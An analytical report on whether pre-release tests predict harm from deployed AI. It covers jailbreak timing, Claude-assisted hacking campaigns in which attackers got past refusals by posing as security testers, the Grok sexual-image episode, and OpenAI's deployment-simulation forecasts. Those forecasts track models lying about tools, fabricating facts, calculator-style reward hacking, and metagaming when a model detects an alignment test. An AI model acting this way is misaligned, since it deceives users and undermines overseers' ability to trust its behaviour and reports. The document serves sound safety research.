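The time it takes to jailbreak a model varies widely between companies and subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) reports that some companies' recent models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. In one comparison, biological misuse took five hours and other harmful content took 10 minutes. This difference helps explain why, as he describes, a model can look robust in its system card and people still quickly post toxic outputs online. The developer may have tested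 and defended one subject well, while the public tried all of them.

Fable 5 seems to continue the improvement, although AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time needed to obtain them did not measure the safeguards' relative strength. AISI tested the safeguards on long hacking tasks rather than biology questions, and had to adapt its methods to do so. In February 2026 it had also published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an expert may now achieve more in an hour than in 2025.

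Finding no universal jailbreak in a fixed number of hours is weaker evidence than it sounds. If people find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate per hour of effort, a thousand hours without one rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 330 hours. The 20 or so hours that contestants may have spent on Fable 5 itself rule out only a rate above about one per seven hours.

Now suppose the true rate is one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours of attempts. Testers who work for 1,000 hours have a 90% chance of finding none. Anthropic said that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of just 100 million users spends an hour a day trying to jailbreak it, the public puts in 10,000 hours daily. The public then has a 63% chance of finding a universal jailbreak on the first day and a 95% chance within three days.

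The real rate is not constant, and some people's hours are more productive than others'. Most members of the public will try tricks that the developer has already blocked, so a million of their hours may reveal less than a thousand by specialists. Anthropic evidently didn't treat all hours alike. After reporting 1,000 hours in the bounty without a universal jailbreak, it promised no more than "several days", even though one expert attacking continuously for a week would spend only 168 hours.

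Professional testers can also have advantages that outsiders lack. In earlier work, Anthropic gave government testers at the British and American institutes the classifiers' scores, which showed how close an attack had come to working. The company found that sustained work of this kind uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation did (Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*).

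But attackers share what they find, build on one another's work, and can keep trying for as long as the model is available. Those who want to use a jailbreak also have no reason to report it, so the known jailbreaks probably come disproportionately from people who wanted credit or a reward.

The time testers take to succeed, which AISI reports, is a more useful forecast than the number of hours spent without success. Outsiders can compare it with the date of the first serious jailbreak, especially if testers also state their skill, their access and the severity of what they found. AISI's report on Fable 5 came close to providing this, and a reader who gave it more weight than the 1,000 hours would have been less surprised by a jailbreak in the first week.

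The harm a jailbreak does also depends on how long it keeps working. Anthropic's strategy was to detect attacks and stop them quickly, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. The June episode was a poor test of that strategy because the model was offline for almost all the time the company was working on the fix.

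## Cyberattacks and sexual images made with released models

Anthropic had relied on catching attackers after release well before Fable 5. In 2025 it published accounts of two hacking campaigns that criminals and spies had run with its Claude models until the company noticed and banned the attackers. Weeks after the second account, users of Elon Musk's social network X began making sexual images of real people with Grok, a chatbot from his company xAI. Developers test hacking ability more closely than almost anything else. Making the images required far less capability from the model, and the published record on that risk is mostly written assessments.

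### Two campaigns run with Claude

In the first campaign, a criminal stole data from organisations and threatened to expose it unless they paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks and to work out how much to demand. In the ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

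Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* in November 2025. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

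That share is hard to check. Anthropic inferred it from its own records, partly from the speed of the requests, which reached several per second. The speed shows that software issued the commands, but not how much of the judgement came from the model. The share also depends on how the work is measured. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. The person's share of the time was small, but the attackers had also picked the victim, built the system around Claude and decided whether to go ahead.

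Anthropic's descriptions of the extortion case have also varied. In August its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODAloop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. By November Anthropic was saying that people had still very much been directing that summer's operations, in contrast to the espionage campaign.

### Whether the campaigns contradict the tests

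Anthropic does not name the version of Claude that the attackers used in either account, so outsiders cannot compare the campaigns with the hacking scores in a particular system card. A rough comparison is possible with o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. If another leading model from the same year did most of the work in an espionage campaign, models of that generation might not have been below such a threshold.

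The answer depends on whether the threshold concerns a model alone or a model used by a capable team. The espionage group was well resourced, and it relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security tools, with little advanced exploit development. The campaign is therefore compatible with a judgement that the models of 2025 could not carry out serious attacks by themselves. But like Sean Heelan's use of o3 to find a Linux flaw, it shows that a model that cannot do this can still be very useful to skilled people.

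Repeated attempts also help an attacker who moves from one target to the next. If "a handful" means three, the group got into one target in ten. At that rate, an attacker who tries 30 targets has a 96% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts are independent.

In another respect, tests may have made the model look more useful than it was. During the campaign, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work. In a test with an automatic checker, a false claim scores zero, but the attackers had to check Claude's claims themselves. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

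The company had expected models' hacking abilities to grow, but wrote that it was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale. Capability tests don't forecast that speed, because how many people try, and how soon, depends on money, motives and how easily they can get around the safeguards. In both campaigns the attackers got past Claude's training to refuse harmful work by posing as legitimate security testers.

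### Sexual images made with Grok

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced an "Edit Image" button on pictures posted to X, including other people's. In the following days, users got Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Much of this happened through the @Grok account, which replies to users on X and posts its images publicly by default. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated X Corp. and xAI under the country's privacy law for businesses. The resulting report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), gives the fullest public account of what the two companies had done beforehand.

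The New York Times estimated that Grok had made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million over 11 days, including images of men and children. It classed 12,995 of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

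CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the sexualised images showed children. That corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so even if the sample was random and every image was classified correctly, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The classification adds more uncertainty because CCDH used an AI tool for it and did not look at users' prompts. Its figures therefore include any images of invented people, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. The totals estimate how many sexualised images Grok made, not how many people it harmed, since one person may appear in hundreds of them.

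The Canadian commissioner took no position on the exact number. X Corp., which runs X, told the commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. Counting only confirmed reports would have made the episode look tiny. xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images in its separate Grok app.

### What X and xAI had assessed beforehand

xAI had foreseen this kind of misuse. In a privacy assessment of Grok, it wrote that someone could use the model to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It expected its safeguards to contain the problem, along with limits on how much people could do without logging in, and it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI did not consider that a large number of users might make such images if the safeguards were too weak.

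The assessment also didn't cover the @Grok account separately. xAI argued that the account was another way to reach existing features and involved no new data processing. Even if so, an image posted in a public thread can hurt the person in it far more than one that stays in a private chat. X Corp.'s own assessment covered Aurora, an image model that xAI had replaced in July 2025, and didn't include the newer model, Grok Imagine, until March 2026.

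The EU's Digital Services Act separately required X to assess risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item".

Both companies therefore made forecasts that were badly wrong. But the forecasts came from reasoning about safeguards, and none of these accounts includes a measurement of how often the safeguards worked. xAI told the commissioner that it filtered users' requests and Grok's output. It may have tested these filters without publishing the results. Its publishing record was poor at the time. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had released its main new model that July without a system card.

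A useful test would have been simple, because testers only needed to check whether the product would make the images when asked. They could not have used pictures of children, since producing sexual images of children is a crime, but they could have used photographs of consenting adults. If even one request in ten had produced an image, 50 attempts would have had a more than 99% chance of revealing the problem.

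Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, had done something similar months earlier. The first time she used Grok Imagine, it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift, though she hadn't asked for nudity. RAINN, an American organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, quoted her in 2025 in a piece with its forecast in the title, *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. Her single informal trial gave a better warning than the companies' written assessments, though it could not have shown how many people would use the tool to make such videos.

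The companies argued that "adversarial users" had deliberately got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. If so, testers who used only blunt requests might have missed the fault, just as they would miss the past-tense trick. But Weatherbed's experience suggests that users did not always need to disguise their requests.

When a company tests also matters. xAI had given the @Grok account the ability to edit images in the spring and had released Grok Imagine in July. The change just before the surge was a new button. Even a thorough test of the model in July would have needed repeating in December, with the new button and with replies appearing in public threads. Developers usually test individual models, and a company that tests only when it releases a new one will miss a risk that comes from a change in the product.

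### What the regulators found

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded in June 2026 that both companies had broken the law, because they had no valid consent from the people in the pictures and because no reasonable person would consider this use of their data appropriate. The companies introduced the main technical restrictions more than ten days after starting their crisis procedure. X Corp. said its changes had cut violations by about half, but the commissioner objected that the original number of violations was unknown. Both companies rejected the findings and declined to suspend Grok Imagine, though they agreed to yearly outside audits of the safeguards. The commissioner cannot force them to comply, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

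One outside measurement suggests a larger improvement. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it examined from the last week of December, and in close to 10% of those it sampled in mid-January. These results need not match the company's figure, which concerns breaches of its rules, because AI Forensics also counted ordinary swimwear. But Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which cites Reuters.

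Other regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a case in January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, shows that it was still gathering evidence on illegal content and had made no finding. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, according to Vergnolle. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in February. A researcher who waited for official findings to record an outcome would have had only Canada's, which came six months after the event, and no official count of the images.

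### What detected misuse looks like

The two Claude campaigns became well known because they were unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes them as the most notable and novel the company found, not as typical misuse. Such a selection cannot show how common each kind of misuse is.

A less selective source is a set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of them had used Claude to make offensive tools such as malware. That supports developers' decision to test hacking ability. But the set contains only accounts banned for hacking, so it cannot show how hacking compares with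 fraud or other misuse.

Much of the fraud that Anthropic has described needs no dangerous ability. Its August 2025 report covers a chatbot for romance scams, a store selling stolen payment cards and a service for creating false identities. It also describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences, to earn money for the regime. About 61% of their use of Claude was ordinary work on the visible parts of websites and another 26% was general programming, and nearly all of those requests would have been harmless from someone else.

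A capability test would be of little use against this, because it is already well known that the models can program, and developers sell them for that purpose. A safeguard test would also be of limited use, because the wrongdoing depends on who is asking and why, and the request may not show either. To catch such cases, a developer has to watch accounts over time.

The September 2026 report groups misuse into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. Only hacking, biological misuse and perhaps influence operations overlap with OpenAI's preparedness tests for GPT-4o. The comparison is loose because the lists come from different companies and years, and developers also run ordinary refusal tests that may include requests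 for help with fraud.

Part of this mismatch is sensible. Developers test for biological weapons because one successful attack could kill a great many people, even if such attacks are rare. If they allocated testing by the number of cases, they would spend most of their effort on scams. The mismatch is harder to defend when a harm is both widespread and easy to test for, as it was with Grok.

Even within hacking, tests emphasize different abilities from those that matter most in misuse. Anthropic thinks the greater danger is that attackers can work faster and against more targets at every stage of an attack, whereas many commentators worry most about models developing exploits. In one group of extortion cases, most intrusions began with stolen login details. One of the criminals broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. A benchmark that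 measures whether a model can find a new flaw would be little help in predicting how fast the model would let a criminal go through 200 companies' files.

In one exception from the same report, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, a task close to what hacking benchmarks measure. One of the group's projects found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only some of them.

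Anthropic also tries to judge how much speed, scale and depth AI added in each case. It has no comparison group, so these judgments are informed impressions. A skilled gang might have broken into the same companies without AI, but more slowly.

### Misuse that no developer sees

The number of misuse cases a developer finds depends on how hard it looks as well as on how much misuse there is. If 1,000 criminals use a model and the developer catches 5% of them, it can report 50 cases. If it later catches 10% and the number of criminals stays the same, it can report 100, and misuse appears to have doubled.

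Detection can also make release tests seem to predict harm better than they do. A developer that finds a model good at hacking will probably build more monitoring for hacking, and will then find more of it. After the extortion campaign, for example, Anthropic began building a classifier for that activity. A risk that no test picked out gets less attention both before and after release, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that leaving it out of the tests was right.

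The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's strongest models in the September 2026 report. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse it describes involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models. The safeguards may be the reason, and Anthropic says they greatly reduce what the models will do for attackers. But limited access may also be a reason, because only selected organisations could use Mythos, and Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two of the nine months covered.

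Many criminals also use access keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers, so their activity appears to come from a legitimate business. One French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to attack political parties and media organisations for a month.

The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see how people use it. Anyone can download the model and run it on a private computer, where the developer receives no prompts and has no account to ban. A fraud victim may never learn that the criminal used a model, let alone which one. A company that publishes its weights could therefore report no misuse for years even if all its release tests were wrong.

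Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, but it believes the espionage campaign probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too. This is plausible for hacking, because attackers want the most capable model they can get. The trade in stolen keys suggests at least some of them consider Claude worth more than a free model. People who want sexual images or scam messages may need a much less capable model, and have more reason to choose one that nobody monitors.

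Outsiders could estimate the scale of the Grok episode only because the @Grok account had posted its images publicly. If the same users had made the images with an open-weight model and shared them privately, outsiders would not have had 4.6 million images to sample from.

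## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour for the GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations, which outsiders never see, to forecast how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release. They call this method deployment simulation. They published the inaccurate forecasts as well as the accurate ones, so their study is the most direct check available on how well a test predicts behaviour in use.

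### Replaying real conversations

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The simulation has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
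4. A grading model marks every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it marks is the forecast, and the researchers freeze both the forecast and the grading instructions.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same grading on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the two rates.

Because the conversations are real, the researchers don't have to invent situations in which the model might fail. The new model takes over some conversations partway through, but, as in OpenAI's long scripted tests, it writes only the last reply. If GPT-5.4 tended to draw people into a delusion over twenty replies, the simulation could miss it, because GPT-5.2 would have written the first nineteen. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Such gradual failures may be too rare to affect the averages, or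 the simulated turns may not have reproduced them.

### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 are with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 is only the starting point, so there are three releases to forecast.

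The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate, sexual content and unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are ways of misleading the user, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The list does not include sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

All the rates are low, but they vary widely. The problem graders found most often in GPT-5.4 was that it presented something as true when its own reasoning indicated otherwise, which happened in 322 of every 100,000 replies. Unsafe help with self-harm appeared in 3.7 of every 100,000. A forecasting error of five per 100,000 would be small for the first problem but larger than the rate itself for the second.

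The researchers therefore measure most errors as ratios. The multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. Forecasting 10 cases when 20 occur gives an error of 2, as does forecasting 20 when 10 occur. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite or undefined, so the researchers calculate the rate for *K* cases in *N* replies as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). Zero cases in 200,000 replies then count as 0.25 per 100,000.

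OpenAI compared the simulation with two forecasts that take fewer resources. The first is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. The second is based on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI relies on these tests for system cards and launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories.

The researchers had to convert failure rates on these hard prompts into forecasts of everyday behaviour. For each category, they plotted the test scores of three earlier models against those models' real rates, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line. On help with non-violent crime, for example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, about 16 times as high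 and close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0.

### Whether a fault becomes more or less common

To forecast whether each fault would become more or less common in a new model, the researchers compared its simulated rates in the old and new models. They then checked the forecasts for faults whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories that Challenging Prompts cover, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the prompts got it right in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

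Three of the prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. In the ten cases where the prompts did predict a change, they were right in seven and the simulation was right in nine. Counting the other three as wrong is still fair, because a test that never finds a failure gives no warning. In real use, extremist content became more than five times as common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, although it remained very rare.

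In a forum post announcing the work, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% to their GPT-5.4 study, but the figure combines all three releases. The researchers made their predictions for the two earlier releases after those models were in use. Four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The simulation was correct in all four and the prompts in two, which also favours the simulation, though the sample is small.

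It is easier to forecast whether misbehaviour will become more or less common from one model to the next than to forecast its rate, because an error that affects both models equally cancels out. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but a developer would still have known to expect more hateful content.

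### How often a fault occurs

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because some faults are always much more common than others. Anyone who knows that models invent facts far more often than they praise extremists can get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with the published rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates do almost as well, at about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

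The researchers' formal test gave a similar result. If a forecast gives a fault a probability *q*, and graders then find it in *K* of *N* replies, the forecast's score is −[*K* ln *q* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *q*)]/*N*. Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores best on average when it equals the true rate. The simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66).

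A few categories largely decide that average:

| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
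| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was accurate. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation came within 5% of the new figure. But the poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out that gain in the scoring, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The forecast also did not predict that replies encouraging emotional reliance would become two and a half times as common, although OpenAI had introduced special tests for emotional reliance only months before.

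Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed. It was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is bound to be a bad forecast in categories selected for having changed. A developer does not know before release which categories those will be.

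The simulation beat Challenging Prompts more easily, coming closer to the real rate in six of their nine categories. How convincing that is depends on which version of the forecasts one uses.

### Forecasts made before and after the release

The researchers publicly filed their predictions and methods on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the main forecasts were made without knowledge of the results. However, OpenAI could not have used those forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

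Once they had seen the outcomes, the researchers found one mistake in each of the two rival forecasts. Correcting them made both rivals stronger. The paper reports how the simulation did at every stage:

| Version of the analysis | *p*-value against the last model's rates | *p*-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind | 0.20 | 0.006 |
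| Final, with corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Each *p*-value is the chance of an advantage at least this large if the simulation were no better than its rival. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the forecasts made before the release were not significantly better than either rival. The final *p*-value of 0.047 is just below that threshold, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

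The simulation may still be useful. A test on nine or 20 categories can easily miss a real advantage, and the improvement between March and April suggests that much of the error came from faults that engineers can fix. But the evidence that simulation forecasts a new model's rates better than the previous model's record does is still weak, and using that record takes almost no work.

### The miss on calculator hacking

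In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI describes it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. It probably does little harm to any one user, though people may trust a figure more if they think the model looked it up.

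The method's main success in finding something new involved the same fault, calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have revealed the fault beforehand, although nothing in the old conversations pointed to it. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT during the period. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because calculator hacking was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it.

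For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, but graders found 35.2, a multiplicative error of 21. In 700,000 replies, those rates amount to about 12 and 246 cases. A developer who trusted the simulation would have expected the rate to fall by about 85% from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it more than tripled. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given an error of 3.2.

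Occasional errors this large also make the other forecasts harder to trust. If a simulation predicts a sharp rise in some fault, the developer has to decide whether to delay the model or doubt the simulation. OpenAI acknowledges that even rare large errors give developers reason to doubt it.

### Errors from the set-up and from changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated conditions differ from those of the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. The researchers separated these causes after the release, when they also had users' conversations with GPT-5.4.

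To measure the effect of the simulated conditions, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations and compared them with its original replies. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference beyond chance came from the simulation. To measure the effect of the change in conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with its simulated replies in conversations from its own period.

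The two effects multiply, and they can partly cancel. If unrealistic conditions halve the rate of a fault while the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast will be 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the true rate. It will be off by a factor of 1.33, which is less than either effect would cause alone.

Unrealistic conditions caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the conditions must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they sampled replies through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this, which should prevent some of the worst misses, but the figure of 2.5 comes from one release and was calculated in hindsight.

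A developer could also correct for a constant bias by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For hateful content this gives 17.8 × 25.1/14.3 = 31 per 100,000, which is closer to the real rate of 39.0 than the original forecast of 25.1. In the nine categories with the necessary figures in the paper, the adjustment would have clearly improved four forecasts and clearly worsened two. These are too few cases to recommend the adjustment, but testing it on the next release would take little work.

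Changes in the conversations people have with models may matter more in future. GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2, and people seem to have used the two in much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a big change in what a model can do. The results also do not show how well it would work after a change in the product around the model. For example, conversations with Grok from before X introduced its "Edit Image" button would have contained few requests of the kind that followed.

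Rates of misbehaviour also change while the model stays the same. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than they changed from one release to the next, although OpenAI also altered system prompts and other settings during those weeks. The researchers measured GPT-5.4 only in the second and third weeks after its release, so a forecast that was right for those two weeks could be wrong later. They now think it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations.

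### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Williams and colleagues also measured how much simulation reduces GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. They did this in three ways. First, they gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of a task and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. Second, they searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Third, they searched for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

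| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Mentioned being tested for alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, almost the same share as for real traffic.

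The detector identified traditional tests almost perfectly, but it relied largely on obvious signs, such as a question phrased like an exam. The tests included a public mathematics competition and several programming benchmarks. A model has little reason to answer a mathematics problem differently if it knows the problem is a test, so recognising such tests matters little. A model that can recognise a test when asked may also not consider that possibility unprompted. In real use, the detector's false alarms came mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

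The figures are more worrying for alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as scheming that a model might well hide if it detected that it was being watched. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from these tests, more than 500 times as often as in ordinary traffic. The researchers' monitors also classified such thoughts as affecting the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. The study does not measure how much better the model behaved as a result, so it gives good reason to distrust a clean score on an alignment test but can't be used to correct that score.

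Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, so evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain why the simulation gave better forecasts. The main difference is that OpenAI chose the Challenging Prompts because an earlier model had failed on them.

### Simulating agents

Replaying an ordinary chat may require only the conversation, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, so a realistic replay has to reproduce those files as well. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would solve that problem but could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

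Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

To check the realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without those aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 served as both stand-in and judge, and a different judge might notice things that GPT-5.4 misses.

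When the researchers replayed the sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, it misbehaved at close to its real rates. In the same replay, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not yet released, misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The paper presents the GPT-5.5 figures as predictions and doesn't compare them with later outcomes. The evidence for agents is therefore that the replay looks realistic, whereas for chat, forecasts have also been checked against what happened.

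### A public substitute for private conversations

Outsiders cannot sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the anonymised chats. The OpenAI team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply for 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the models' rates in real use.

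Forecasts from WildChat's old public chats were better than one might expect, with an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also hid the models' reasoning from the grader, since outsiders usually cannot see it. For faults that involve misleading the user, the average error rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

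*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast within that range could be from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Such forecasts are accurate enough to separate common faults from very rare ones, but not to detect a doubling in a fault's rate.

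Forecasts based on WildChat were very inaccurate for faults involving tools and longer tasks. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so they rarely give a model the chance to lie about a tool or unfinished work.

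Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of these models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also shows up in extreme situations. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults such as making things up. They warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

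An outsider who runs such a test still cannot tell which forecasts are badly wrong. OpenAI could measure the errors in the WildChat forecasts only because it had the real rates. Other developers would have to publish similar comparisons before anyone could know how well the method works for their models.

### Failures too rare to sample

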